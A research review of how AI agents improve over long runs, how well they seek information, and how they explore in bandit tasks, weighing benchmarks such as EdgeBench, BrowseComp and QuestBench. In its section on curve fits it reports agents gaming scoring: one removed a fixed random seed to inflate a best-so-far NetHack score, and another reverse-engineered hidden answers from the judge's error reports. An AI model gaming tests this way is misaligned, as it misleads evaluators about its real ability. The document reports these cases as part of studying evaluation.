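Solving this gives

x/(1 − x) = (t/tmid)^b

which is the log-sigmoid again. On a single task with a few large units, the score would still move in jumps. The researchers prove that the average over many tasks approaches the smooth curve if the tasks have similar midpoints and speeds.

The ratio x/(1 − x) follows a power law only because the derivation assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching required by a fixed factor. If u were ordinary time, the ratio would grow exponentially, multiplying by the same factor every hour. ByteDance did not measure how much one unit helps another or how searching grows with difficulty. It presents the derivation as one mechanism that would be enough to produce the curve.

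The researchers also list conditions under which they expect the law to fail. Progress might stall and restart if a task has a bottleneck that everything else depends on. A few large units could cause visible jumps in the average. Environments that run on their own schedule, such as those where data arrive once a day, may need a different time axis. And if longer work makes new parts of a task achievable, the ceiling will move.

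One condition already looks doubtful. ByteDance has published separate scores for 51 of the tasks, and the scores rise at very different times. After 2 hours, Opus 4.8 had reached 98% of its 12-hour score on the vehicle-routing task but only 15% on the groundwater task. The average across tasks can still be a smooth S-curve, but then tmid and b depend partly on which tasks the benchmark includes, as the slope of a token curve does.

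### How much does a good fit prove?

Some of the regularity comes from the scoring. A best-so-far score can never fall, and it tends to rise more slowly over time even if the agent submits random guesses, because each new record is harder to beat. While ByteDance was developing the tasks, an agent exploited best-so-far scoring in NetHack by removing a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more. Over 311 submissions, its best result was 1,501 and its average was 484. Another agent, working on a fluid-flow problem, used the judge's error reports to work out the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions. It got a perfect score, while the best solution based on physics got 0.165 out of 1. ByteDance revised or dropped the tasks where it found such tricks and limited the feedback, but a rising score can still partly reflect what an agent has learned about the judge.

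Averaging 402 rising curves then removes most of the remaining irregularity, so it is easier than it sounds for a fitted curve to explain over 99% of the variation. ByteDance compared the log-sigmoid with several alternatives and found an error of 0.390 points for the log-sigmoid and 0.717 for the worst alternative, a straight line against the logarithm of time. Unexplained variation grows with the square of the error, so even the straight line would explain roughly 99%.

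The log-probit, which replaces the log-sigmoid with the cumulative form of a bell curve, had an error of 0.398. The researchers acknowledge that the data therefore can't distinguish between the two, and they prefer the log-sigmoid because of the mechanism behind it. But the log-probit has a mechanism too. If every unit takes a certain amount of work, these amounts form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and no unit helps with any other, the average score would follow a log-probit. An agent that builds on its earlier progress could therefore produce nearly the same curve as one that works through unrelated problems, easiest first.

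The ceiling is also uncertain. The table compares GLM-5.1's published averages with two log-sigmoids that pass through the first and last averages but have ceilings of 54 and 97.

| Hours | GLM-5.1 | Ceiling 54, b = 0.5 | Ceiling 97, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| 4 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 30.1 |
| 6 | 32.9 | 33.2 | 32.7 |
| 8 | 34.9 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 36.4 | 36.1 |
| 12 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
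| 72 | not published | 45.6 | 50.3 |

Both curves stay within 0.4 points of every measurement, but GLM-5.1 would never get much past half marks under one and could eventually get nearly full marks under the other. The full curves contain more measurements, which should narrow the range of possible final scores. Still, a close fit over 12 hours is weak evidence of where progress would end. ByteDance itself treats Smax as the score attainable in the range it fitted, not as an absolute limit.

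### Hours and tokens

Many studies of inference compute find log-linear scaling, as METR notes in its review, while *EdgeBench* finds a curve that bends. Measuring in hours instead of tokens doesn't explain the difference. If an agent uses tokens at a steady rate, switching from hours to tokens moves the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape.

The results are compatible because a log-sigmoid is nearly straight around its midpoint, and how much the curve visibly bends depends on the agent and the range. A straight line through GPT-5.5's scores at 2 and 12 hours misses the four scores in between by at most 0.8 points. For Opus 4.8, a line drawn the same way misses by up to 1.9 points, because the model gained 6.7 points between hours 2 and 4 but only 4.1 between hours 4 and 8.

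Some of the flattening in other studies comes from agents that stop before their time runs out. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs the agent chose to stop, typically after about a third of the time allowed. The slope of the average curve is the share of agents still working multiplied by those agents' average rate of progress. Separating these factors showed that early stopping caused 28% of the late flattening. The two models that stopped earliest gained the least per hour allowed, but they ranked first and second in gains per hour worked.

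*EdgeBench* avoids this problem by not letting agents stop, so its curves should reflect progress more directly. But an agent can keep running after it has stopped trying to improve its work. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), which tests agents on 50 circuit-design tasks, a model on its lowest reasoning setting gained nothing after the second hour. In every run that had not succeeded after six hours, the agent had last changed its circuit within the first hour. The same model on its highest setting gained another 10 percentage points after the second hour.

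### Learning from experience or taking more chances

A score that rises over 12 hours could mean that the agent is learning from feedback, or only that it has had more chances to get lucky. ByteDance tested this on 17 tasks by comparing two ways for Opus 4.8 to spend 12 hours. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and record of feedback. In the other, it started from scratch every two hours, and only the best of its six attempts counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the restarts averaged 36.1.

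So luck does not account for all of the improvement. But the comparison doesn't show that solving one part makes the next part easier, because two-hour attempts would also fall short if the task just took more than two hours.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage in continuing on AutoLab and on FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit. They replayed recorded runs under different rules. Taking time from a run that was still working and giving it to a fresh attempt lowered scores by 5.8 points on AutoLab and 5.1 on FrontierSWE. Starting a fresh attempt only after an agent had quit raised them by 4.4 and 3.5 points, because it used time that would otherwise have been unused.

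Their data also bear on the equation behind the log-sigmoid. They compared runs by the same model on the same task after the same amount of time. Over the next tenth of the time limit, a run that was 10 points behind the others gained 2.4 more points than they did on AutoLab, and 3.0 more on FrontierSWE. This fits the factor 1 − x, which makes progress faster when more of the score is left to gain. The factor x makes past progress speed up future progress. Its effect should be clearest early in a run, when an agent that is behind should fall further behind. Neither this comparison nor the restart experiment isolates that effect.

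ByteDance also tested the effect of memory by running Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with context lengths of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. The agent scored higher with the longer context, by 5.8 points after 2 hours and 4.4 after 12. If the longer context helped mainly by letting the agent remember more of its experience, the gap should have grown as experience accumulated. The agent could also keep notes and earlier versions in its files, which may be why the shorter context did not hold it back more as the run went on.

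The harness affects the curve too. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) used the games from *EdgeBench* and revised the harness every two hours or every three submissions, whichever came first. Over 12 hours, this beat an unchanged harness by 13.3% with Opus 4.8 and by 8.5% with GPT-5.4, averaged over two runs. In the circuit-design study, the choice of harness mattered less over time. With the same model, five harnesses scored between 56% and 72% after two hours, but between 80% and 86% after six. A good harness may therefore help some agents mostly by getting them to similar scores sooner, which would affect tmid more than Smax.

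### Have other groups confirmed the law?

Since July, other groups have used the curve more than they have tested it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams, with one agent hiring and directing up to eight others. They fitted the same kind of curve to 784 runs on 49 *EdgeBench* tasks. Teams started more slowly because they spent time hiring and planning, but those with two or four hired agents overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours of estimated running time and stayed ahead for the rest of the 12-hour window. The curve is therefore a convenient way to summarise long runs by a different kind of agent. But *Avalon-M1* used ByteDance's tasks and assumed its formula, so it does not independently test either.

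In the circuit-design study, which used its own tasks, going from two hours to six raised the success rates of all five agents in the main comparison by 14 to 20 percentage points. Its researchers describe this as consistent with *EdgeBench*. Measurements at two points in time can confirm that more time helps, but they can't establish the shape of the curve.

A proper replication would need new tasks, measurements from the first few minutes to several days, and a comparison of rival curves on hours not used to fit them. Outsiders can't yet fully redo ByteDance's analysis because the company has released 51 of the 134 tasks, including only 4 of the 39 in science and machine learning. Zheng, Chen and colleagues also point out that the results come without data on individual runs.

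### Do newer models learn faster?

The log-sigmoid describes one model over one run. ByteDance also tested whether newer models improve more in a fixed time. It chose 18 tasks on which models released between September 2025 and May 2026 did about equally well on their first attempt, averaging around 7 points. It then measured how much each model's score rose in two hours and called this the model's learning speed.

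GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, released 221 days earlier. A line fitted to the two best models at each date has the gain doubling roughly every three months. A larger fraction of newer models' submissions improved on their best score, although these models did not consistently submit more often. This suggests that they were using the feedback better.

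This measure of "learning speed" also reflects differences other than speed. A model's two-hour gain can grow because it approaches the same maximum score sooner or because its maximum score is higher, and only the first is faster learning. Models with similar first attempts may also differ in knowledge, since a newer model may know more about a subject but need a few rounds of feedback before that knowledge raises its score. And because the limit is in hours, a model running on faster hardware can do more work.

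The trend also has to end on this set of tasks, because an agent that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93. To follow it further, researchers would have to use harder tasks or measure how long each new model takes to reach a fixed score.

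## Does the ability to seek information grow with scale?

In *EdgeBench*, an agent got a score after every submission. Many tasks offer no such feedback, so the agent has to choose searches, questions or experiments to learn what the task requires. It may have to find a fact that is already on the web, or work out which fact is missing. An agent can be good at one and poor at the other, and there is much more evidence about how scale affects finding facts than about how it affects asking questions.

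### What a good question is worth

Information theory offers a way to measure how good a question is. With n equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty H is log2 n bits. A question's expected information gain is the uncertainty before the question minus the average uncertainty after it:

EIG = H − Σ P(a)·H(a)

Here P(a) is the probability of getting answer a, H(a) is the uncertainty that remains after that answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers.

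In Twenty Questions, one player picks an item and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. With 64 equally likely items, the uncertainty is 6 bits. A question that splits the items evenly leaves 32 whatever the answer, which reduces the uncertainty to 5 bits. Each such question gains one bit, so six always identify the item. Guessing a single item first gains only 0.12 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no, which rules out just one item. A player who guesses items one by one needs about 32 questions on average.

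The gap widens as the number of items grows. With 1,024 items, even splits take 10 questions, while guessing takes about 512. Each time the number of items doubles, splitting evenly takes one more question, but guessing takes about twice as many as before.

### Finding facts on the web

An agent searching the web can't calculate expected information gain exactly, because it has no list of the possibilities. It has to judge which search is likely to narrow them down. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests this with 1,266 questions about obscure facts. Answering one can require visiting tens or hundreds of websites, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025).

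Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who trained the search agent AgentFounder at Alibaba, give an example of this kind of question, whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. The agent has to identify the buyer that placed equal numbers of firm orders and options at an air show named after a city that has a museum with a pyramid in front. It has to work out from further clues that this is the 2025 Paris Air Show, then go through the orders until it finds Riyadh Air.

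BrowseComp's early scores were low partly because its questions were chosen to be ones that existing models failed. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that human trainers wrote the questions and confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, could not answer them. In the first results, reported in Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 scored close to zero even when they could browse, and the reasoning model o1 scored nearly 10% without browsing. The released version of Deep Research, which OpenAI had trained for persistent browsing, scored 51.5%. Web access evidently helped a model little if it had not learned to search. Deep Research was also often very confident in wrong answers, which makes it harder for an agent to stop at the right time.

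Accuracy on BrowseComp rises smoothly with inference compute, according to Galileo (2026), a vendor of evaluation software, but a smooth rise is consistent with several kinds of curve. Su and colleagues report that their 30-billion-parameter model answered 31.5% of the questions in one attempt and 75.8% in at least one of 16 attempts. They describe the curve as gradually saturating, since going from 16 attempts to 18 added only 1.16 points. But the exponentiated power law that Brown's team used for coverage, fitted to the results for 1 and 16 attempts, predicts a gain of only about 1.25 points, so the small gain is not evidence of a ceiling. Dividing the work among agents helped much less in Kim and colleagues' tests on a related benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus.

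By late 2026, BrowseComp had become a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers have leaked onto the web through papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where an agent can come across them while searching. Published scores also mix bare models with complete research systems, according to Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard, so a higher score may come from a better harness.

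### Is it size or training?

The AgentFounder experiments allow a cleaner comparison, because Su and colleagues trained several versions from one model family, Qwen3. Before the usual fine-tuning, they pretrained AgentFounder on about 300 billion extra tokens of text about how agents act. Some of this text paired questions with a plan and a first search. The rest came from recorded runs. For each step of a run, a language model proposed alternative actions, and the training text listed the options, the agent's choice and the result. The text ended by stating whether the run had succeeded.

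| Model | Parameters | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose Qwen3 | 30 billion | 0.5% |
| General-purpose Qwen3 | 235 billion | 2.3% |
| Qwen3 fine-tuned on agent demonstrations | 30 billion | 28.6% |
| AgentFounder (extra pretraining, same fine-tuning) | 30 billion | 39.9% |

Making the general-purpose model eight times as large added less than two points, while training a model of the smaller size as an agent added nearly 40. Size mattered more on GAIA, an easier set of research questions, where the larger general-purpose model scored 46% and the smaller one 36%.

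AgentFounder's average accuracy on a group of research benchmarks rose with size, from 20.4% with 1 billion parameters to 32.7% with 4 billion and 48.9% with 30 billion. Different curves fitted to these results give very different predictions for larger models, as the next table shows. The first two curves pass exactly through the results for the smallest and largest models, and the log-sigmoid passes through all three.

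| Curve | 1 billion | 4 billion | 30 billion | 300 billion | 3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 20.4% | 32.0% | 48.9% | 68% | 87% |
| Power law in the failure rate | 20.4% | 33.6% | 48.9% | 62% | 72% |
| Log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 62% | 20.4% | 32.7% | 48.9% | 58% | 61% |

All three curves come within a point of every measurement, but their predictions differ by 26 points at 3 trillion model parameters. The log-sigmoid fits perfectly, but this means little because it has three adjustable parameters and only three results to match. A power law in the score itself fits worse, giving 29% for the middle model and passing 100% at about 500 billion model parameters.

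How to measure model size on the horizontal axis is also debatable. The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters, about 3 billion, for each token. By that count, it is smaller than the 4-billion-parameter model.

The 30-billion-parameter AgentFounder also beat two much larger models with different training, DeepSeek-V3.1 (43.0%) and Kimi-K2 (29.6%). Without extra pretraining, it answered 54.2% of questions in at least one of three attempts, and 315 billion tokens of extra pretraining raised this to 62.2%. Nearly half of this gain came from the first 15 billion tokens. Su and colleagues call the relation logarithmic, but they also lengthened the model's context twice as they added data, so not all of the later gain came from more data.

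In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues used RL to train a 4-billion-parameter search agent in simulated environments, where it searched a local collection of documents instead of the live web. Across ten benchmarks, it outperformed specialised agents nearly ten times its size and matched general models nearly a hundred times its size. Simulation made searching about 260 times cheaper during training and cut the waiting time per run from 186 seconds to 0.8. At least some of the limits on search agents have therefore come from how expensive and slow it was to train them.

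### Working out which fact is missing

A web question specifies what the agent should look for. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether models could identify what they needed to know. It removed one necessary fact from each reasoning problem, and the model had to pick, from a list, a question whose answer would make the problem solvable. For instance, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, the right question is how many she had at the start.

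Several models scored over 90% on school mathematics, but none reached 50% on the two harder sets, Logic-Q and Planning-Q. In Logic-Q, the model has to decide whether a statement about a person is true, given a set of rules. In Planning-Q, it has to find the shortest way to rearrange blocks when it doesn't fully know how they are stacked.

| Model | Logic-Q | Planning-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.1% | 10.8% |
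| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 26.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 29.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% |
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% |

Size made no clear difference within the Gemma family. On Planning-Q, the largest model did worst. On Logic-Q, the smallest model failed almost completely, but with four worked examples in the prompt it scored 25%, compared with 26% for the largest. The smallest model probably struggled more with the format than with choosing a question.

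The two models trained to reason at length, o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, did much better. Telling other models to reason step by step had mixed effects. On Planning-Q, it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 8% to 34% but lowered GPT-4o's from 24% to 16%. Training a model to reason therefore seems to matter more than the length of its output.

A model might choose better questions only because it is better at solving the problems. To check this, Li and colleagues looked at problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact. On the Planning-Q problems in this group, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking still chose the right question only 54% of the time, compared with 47% overall.

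On Logic-Q, leaving out the problems that a model couldn't solve made almost no difference. This is weak evidence that asking and solving are separate skills, because the check for solvability was easy to pass. The answers were true or false, and a problem counted as solvable if the model got any one of its completed versions right. Even the smallest Gemma model passed on 1,101 of 1,150 problems, presumably often by guessing.

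A program that systematically searches ten steps deep finds the right question on 99.8% of Logic-Q problems and 94% of Planning-Q problems. The models had no tools, so an agent that can write such a program might do far better than they did. The experiments ended in March 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

### Twenty Questions in the worst case

*Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) had models invent their own questions in Twenty Questions and counted how many they needed to identify the hardest item in a set. The paper proves that with 2^k items and no restrictions on the questions, halving the remaining items with each question takes exactly k questions, and that no strategy has a better worst case.

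One set contained 96 animals, 24 dishes, 6 scientists and 2 weapons, so identifying an item would take seven questions if each one split the remaining items in half. Natural categories don't divide these items evenly. Asking whether the item is an animal gains 0.81 bits, and asking whether it is a weapon gains only 0.12. The table shows the number of questions in the worst case.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Qwen 2.5 72B |
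|---|---|---|
| Model asks its own question each time | 16.2 | 19.2 |
| Model picks from candidate questions | 14.6 | 17.9 |
| Program picks for the highest expected information gain | 13 | 12 |
| Program picks for the best worst case (Game of Thought) | 11.8 | 10.8 |

In the last three methods, a language model wrote the candidate questions. The programs looked three questions ahead, simulating each possible answer, and needed far fewer questions than models that chose for themselves. Much of the models' weakness was therefore in choosing questions, which software around the model can improve.

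Even Game of Thought needed about four or five more questions than the minimum on this set, for several possible reasons. Cui and colleagues had told the models to avoid unnatural questions, such as whether an item's name starts with a letter from A to M, although such questions can split a set almost evenly. Looking further ahead brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because the program could choose only among questions that the model had proposed. In another experiment, where one item mattered far more than all the others, the program found the best strategy when the researchers added a direct question about that item by hand, but did much worse without it.

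GPT-4.1 needed fewer questions than Qwen when the models asked their own, but more when a program chose the questions. Comparing two models from different developers can't show how question quality depends on model size.

### Testing an assumption before acting on it

An agent can also learn by experimenting, as when a person moves a robot arm to see whether it goes where it should. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) presents InfoSeeker, a harness that prompts a model to run such experiments. Before making or revising a plan, the model chooses actions to test its assumptions, carries them out and summarises what it learned.

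They tried it on simulated tasks in which something was hidden or wrong. The table compares its success rate with that of the best of four other planning methods on each task.

| Hidden problem | Gemini 2.0 Flash: best rival | Gemini 2.0 Flash: InfoSeeker | GPT-4o: best rival | GPT-4o: InfoSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm always misses by the same distance | 6% | 80% | 12% | 22% |
| Robot moves opposite to its commands | 18% | 46% | 8% | 44% |
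| Paint tubes have wrong labels | 6% | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| Paint container is already dirty | 60% | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Unknown block in storage, one stack | 22% | 62% | 20% | 34% |
| Unknown block in storage, several stacks | 36% | 34% | 50% | 26% |

The paper's headline gain of 74 points comes from the robot arm with Gemini. Averaged over all six tasks, the gain over the best rival is 28 points with Gemini and 11 with GPT-4o. On the last task, InfoSeeker did worse with both models.

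These gains came without any further training, so the models could already run useful experiments but seldom did so unprompted. They needed an explicit instruction to investigate before acting, and telling them what might be wrong was not enough. On the task with one stack, Fang and Ke gave the other methods the same description of what might be wrong, and the best of them rose only from 22% to 28%. The study tested only two models, so it can't show an effect of size either.

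### What models learn from training, and where it stops working

Developers can also train models to seek information without such instructions. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) surveyed methods for this training in *From Search to Decision* and found progress in deciding when to search, wording queries, choosing among search tools and working within a limited number of searches.

CoBRA teaches a model when to search by comparing its results on the same question with and without a tool, so that it learns to use the tool when it makes a difference. AutoSearch teaches a model how long to keep searching by evaluating the answers it could give along the way. Much of the 2026 work on the number of searches likewise aims to make each search more useful instead of measuring what happens as agents search more. One method trained agents under varying budgets, and they also improved under budgets not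 used in training.

It is easy to train a model to stop searching at the wrong time. A model that learns from a teacher with access to the evidence tends to stop too early, perhaps because the teacher needs to search less. One method reduces this problem by changing how much the model learns from each step.

A model's skill at wording queries transfers less well. Search systems respond to different kinds of query, and strategies learned with one system became less effective with another. But agents trained on a closed collection of documents also improved on the open web.

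Huang and colleagues list three open problems: judging the value of a search before making it, coordinating the separate skills, and adapting to unfamiliar search systems. Judging a search in advance means estimating its expected information gain and weighing that against the resources it would use. This is hard to teach because the agent sees results only from the search it chose.

### Missing training or a limit of the model?

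Most of these failures look more like missing training than a limit of the model. AgentFounder improved greatly at a fixed size, and InfoSeeker improved success on most tasks without changing the model. The training signal may also explain the failures, because an ordinary training problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a model gains little by noticing that something is missing. In Li and colleagues' mix of complete and incomplete Planning-Q problems, 42% lacked a necessary fact, but three leading models answered "not sure" less than 5% of the time, even though the prompt offered that option. Li and colleagues point to earlier findings that training on human feedback encourages overconfidence.

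The poor transfer between search systems is more ambiguous. Training on one system may not require a model to learn a general strategy. If a model trained on many varied systems still did badly on a new one, that would be stronger evidence of a limit in the model or the learning method. The survey also describes controlled comparisons in which the range of documents available during training strongly affected results, while a simple reward for correct answers performed well compared with more elaborate schemes. This suggests that the training environment is an important constraint.

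It is not yet known whether the ability to ask questions follows a scaling law. Finding out would require testing models of several sizes, all trained the same way, on problems where they have to discover what information is missing. The Gemma results come closest, but they cover three old models without long reasoning.

Newer models have not solved the problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

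A final score can't show whether an agent failed because it searched badly or because it misused what it found. To help distinguish the two, Huang and colleagues propose an experiment that changes only the latest search result and keeps the task, the earlier steps and the remaining budget the same. Researchers would then see whether the agent appropriately continues, rewords its query, checks the evidence or stops. Repeating this with models of different sizes would show whether that decision improves with scale.

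## Do decisions under uncertainty improve with scale?

In Twenty Questions, a bad question only wastes a turn. A bad choice can do more harm in many other decisions, because the agent has to earn a reward and gather information with the same action. A doctor who tries a new drug learns how well it works, but the patient may do worse than on the old one. Exploration means giving up some immediate reward to take an action for what it will reveal, while exploitation means taking the action that looks best so far.

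The simplest problem that requires both is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. Each arm pays one unit with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know, and pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others.

### Why the best-looking option can be a trap

Regret measures how much a player loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. If the best arm pays with probability μ*, the regret after T pulls is

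R(T) = T·μ* − expected total reward

Suppose arm A wins with probability 0.6 and arm B with probability 0.5. A greedy player pulls each arm twice, then always pulls the arm with the higher average. Arm A loses both of its first two pulls with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and arm B wins at least one of its first two with probability 0.75. If both happen, B's average stays above zero however often B loses later, so the player never pulls A again and A's average stays at zero.

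At least 12% of greedy players (0.16 × 0.75) therefore get stuck on the worse arm forever. Each of them loses 0.1 per pull, so regret averaged over all greedy players grows linearly with time, reaching at least about 12 after 1,000 pulls and 120 after 10,000. Playing longer doesn't help stuck players because they no longer collect the evidence that would correct their mistake.

A better algorithm, the upper confidence bound method (UCB), adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and pulls the arm with the highest total. A common bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that arm. The bonus shrinks when the player pulls an arm and slowly grows when the player doesn't, so the player eventually retries even an arm with unlucky early results. Thompson sampling does something similar by choosing each arm with a probability equal to its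 estimated chance of being the best.

With either method, regret over T pulls grows only logarithmically. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no algorithm that works well on every bandit can improve on logarithmic growth. For these two arms, the best such algorithm's regret eventually rises by about 11 units for each tenfold increase in pulls, while a greedy player's regret rises tenfold.

In a short game, though, a greedy player who happens to settle on A early can outscore UCB, which is still checking B. An experimenter who counts only the reward from a hundred pulls may therefore wrongly conclude that the greedy player is more skilled.

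### Early models often abandoned the best option

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues ran into this problem in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. In their main game, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four did so 40% of the time. Most games lasted 100 rounds, and each combination of model and prompt played 10 or 20 games. The researchers recorded rewards and also counted the games in which the model never pressed the best button during the second half.

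UCB failed in this way in 2% of games and a greedy algorithm in 48%. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 failed in five of ten games, but its median reward was higher than UCB's. When the researchers extended the game to 500 rounds and ran it 20 times, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button in more than 60% of the runs, and its reward fell well behind.

The only setup that explored reliably was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's average so far, and an instruction to reason step by step. In 40 games of 200 rounds, it abandoned the best button 3% of the time, compared with 12% when the prompt listed every past round instead of the averages. The summary is easy to supply for five buttons but may not exist in a more complicated task, where working out what to summarise is part of the problem.

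Asking GPT-4 for a probability for each button, instead of a single choice, produced the opposite failure. It never abandoned the best button, but it spread its presses fairly evenly until the end. Pressing all five buttons equally often would lose 0.16 every round, so regret would again grow linearly.

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, and Llama 2 did worst. This fits the idea that more capable models explore better, though the three models were also trained differently. They date from 2023, so their failure rates are now only of historical interest. The test design still matters, because in an easier game, with four buttons and a larger gap between their payoffs, most of the GPT-4 prompts avoided the failure even though GPT-4 was mostly behaving greedily.

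### Larger models copy less but still settle early

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) compares model sizes more cleanly, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model played 64 bandits with 10 arms for 50 pulls. When the models reasoned before choosing, the share of arms they tried rose from 40% on average at 2 billion parameters to 65% at 9 billion, but did not rise further at 27 billion. Without reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the arms. The models did almost all of their exploring in the first ten pulls, then stuck with whichever arm had given the highest rewards.

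Larger models were less prone to another error, which was repeating the most frequent action in their history regardless of its reward. Schmied and colleagues tested this by filling the history with up to 100 repetitions of one action. The smallest model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time and the largest only 14%. The researchers think the copying comes from pretraining. Although the largest model rarely copied, it was still greedy.

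The researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's value and act on the result. Its calculations identified the right arm 87% of the time. After a correct calculation, it still made the greedy choice, the best of the arms it had already tried, 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction), and chose the arm that UCB recommended only 21% of the time. The researchers call this a gap between knowing and doing.

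The model was much better at using information than at collecting it. When the researchers made it try every arm once at the start, it came close to UCB's performance.

They then trained the two smaller models by RL on their own reasoning. Regret fell at both sizes, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried about 12% more of the arms but still explored less than UCB. A one-point bonus for each new arm during training helped more, raising the share of arms tried from about 50% to 70%.

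Ordinary rewards may have taught so little exploration because the games were short. With 20 arms and only 50 pulls, the untrained 9- and 27-billion-parameter models had lower regret than UCB, because UCB spent much of the game trying arms. Schmied and colleagues treat that result as an artefact of stopping early. But RL reinforces whatever works in the training games, and fairly greedy play works in games this short. A developer who wants an agent to explore over thousands of steps may need to train it on tasks long enough for exploration to increase the total reward.

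After fine-tuning on 32,000 games played by UCB, the model had about the same regret as UCB. A small transformer can therefore follow a near-optimal strategy on this problem, so its greedy choices before fine-tuning were not due to a limit of the architecture. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that transformers can implement both UCB and Thompson sampling.

These models are far too small and old to represent frontier models. The researchers expected their findings to carry over to larger models but said this needed testing.

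### A small model that seemed to beat the rest

*TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) appears to show that model size does not improve decisions under uncertainty. The study had four open models choose between slot machines, with sentences such as "you earned a token" as the only feedback. Each model played 500 games of 25 pulls and had to answer without reasoning.

| Player | Parameters | Chose the best machine |
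|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 31.6% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 25.4% |
| Thompson sampling | – | 51.1% |
| Random choice | – | 31.8% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that size and good decisions are unrelated here, and suggest that larger models overthink simple tasks, but the data are too unreliable to support this. Qwen3-4B's reported reward is 11,150 tokens from 12,500 pulls, but always pulling the best machine, which pays 65% of the time, would earn only about 8,125. The reported figure is exactly 89.2% of 12,500, so it is probably a count of correct choices. Random choice should pick the better of two machines 50% of the time, not 31.8%. That number matches an average over games with two, three, four and five machines, so the table may be comparing players on different games.

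There may also be a simpler explanation for the winner, which is that it had a habit of answering "2". Machine 2 was the better one in the two-machine game, so a model with that habit would look like an extraordinarily fast learner. Swapping the machines at random between games would have ruled this out.

### Collecting evidence and drawing conclusions from it

A player who does badly in a bandit task may have chosen uninformative pulls or misread the results. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that separates these two errors. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others do so half the time. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, then names the biased one and is scored only on that answer.

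Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. One red result raises that chance to 37.5%, and one green result instead lowers it to about 6%. The best strategy is to always press the available button most likely to be biased, then name the most likely button at the end. This strategy succeeds only 67.8% of the time because short games often don't provide enough evidence.

The researchers split each player's shortfall from optimal play into two parts. They calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have named the right button from the presses the player actually made. The difference between optimal play and this figure is the loss from poor sampling, and the rest of the shortfall is the loss from poor inference. They tested 46 people on 100 games each, and 36 combinations of model and setting on at least 1,400 games each.

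| Player | Lost in sampling | Lost in inference | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points | about 61% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points | about 60% |

People and reasoning models had nearly the same success rate but opposite weaknesses. People pressed nearly the right buttons to gather evidence but interpreted it less well than the models, which drew good conclusions from worse evidence. Every model lost more in sampling (choosing which buttons to press) than people did, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one case.

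Across eight models tested at low and high reasoning effort, extra reasoning cut the inference loss by 10.9 points and the sampling loss by 3.0. The difference wasn't simply due to less reasoning during sampling. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on the sampling rounds and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final decision, yet its sampling benefited less.

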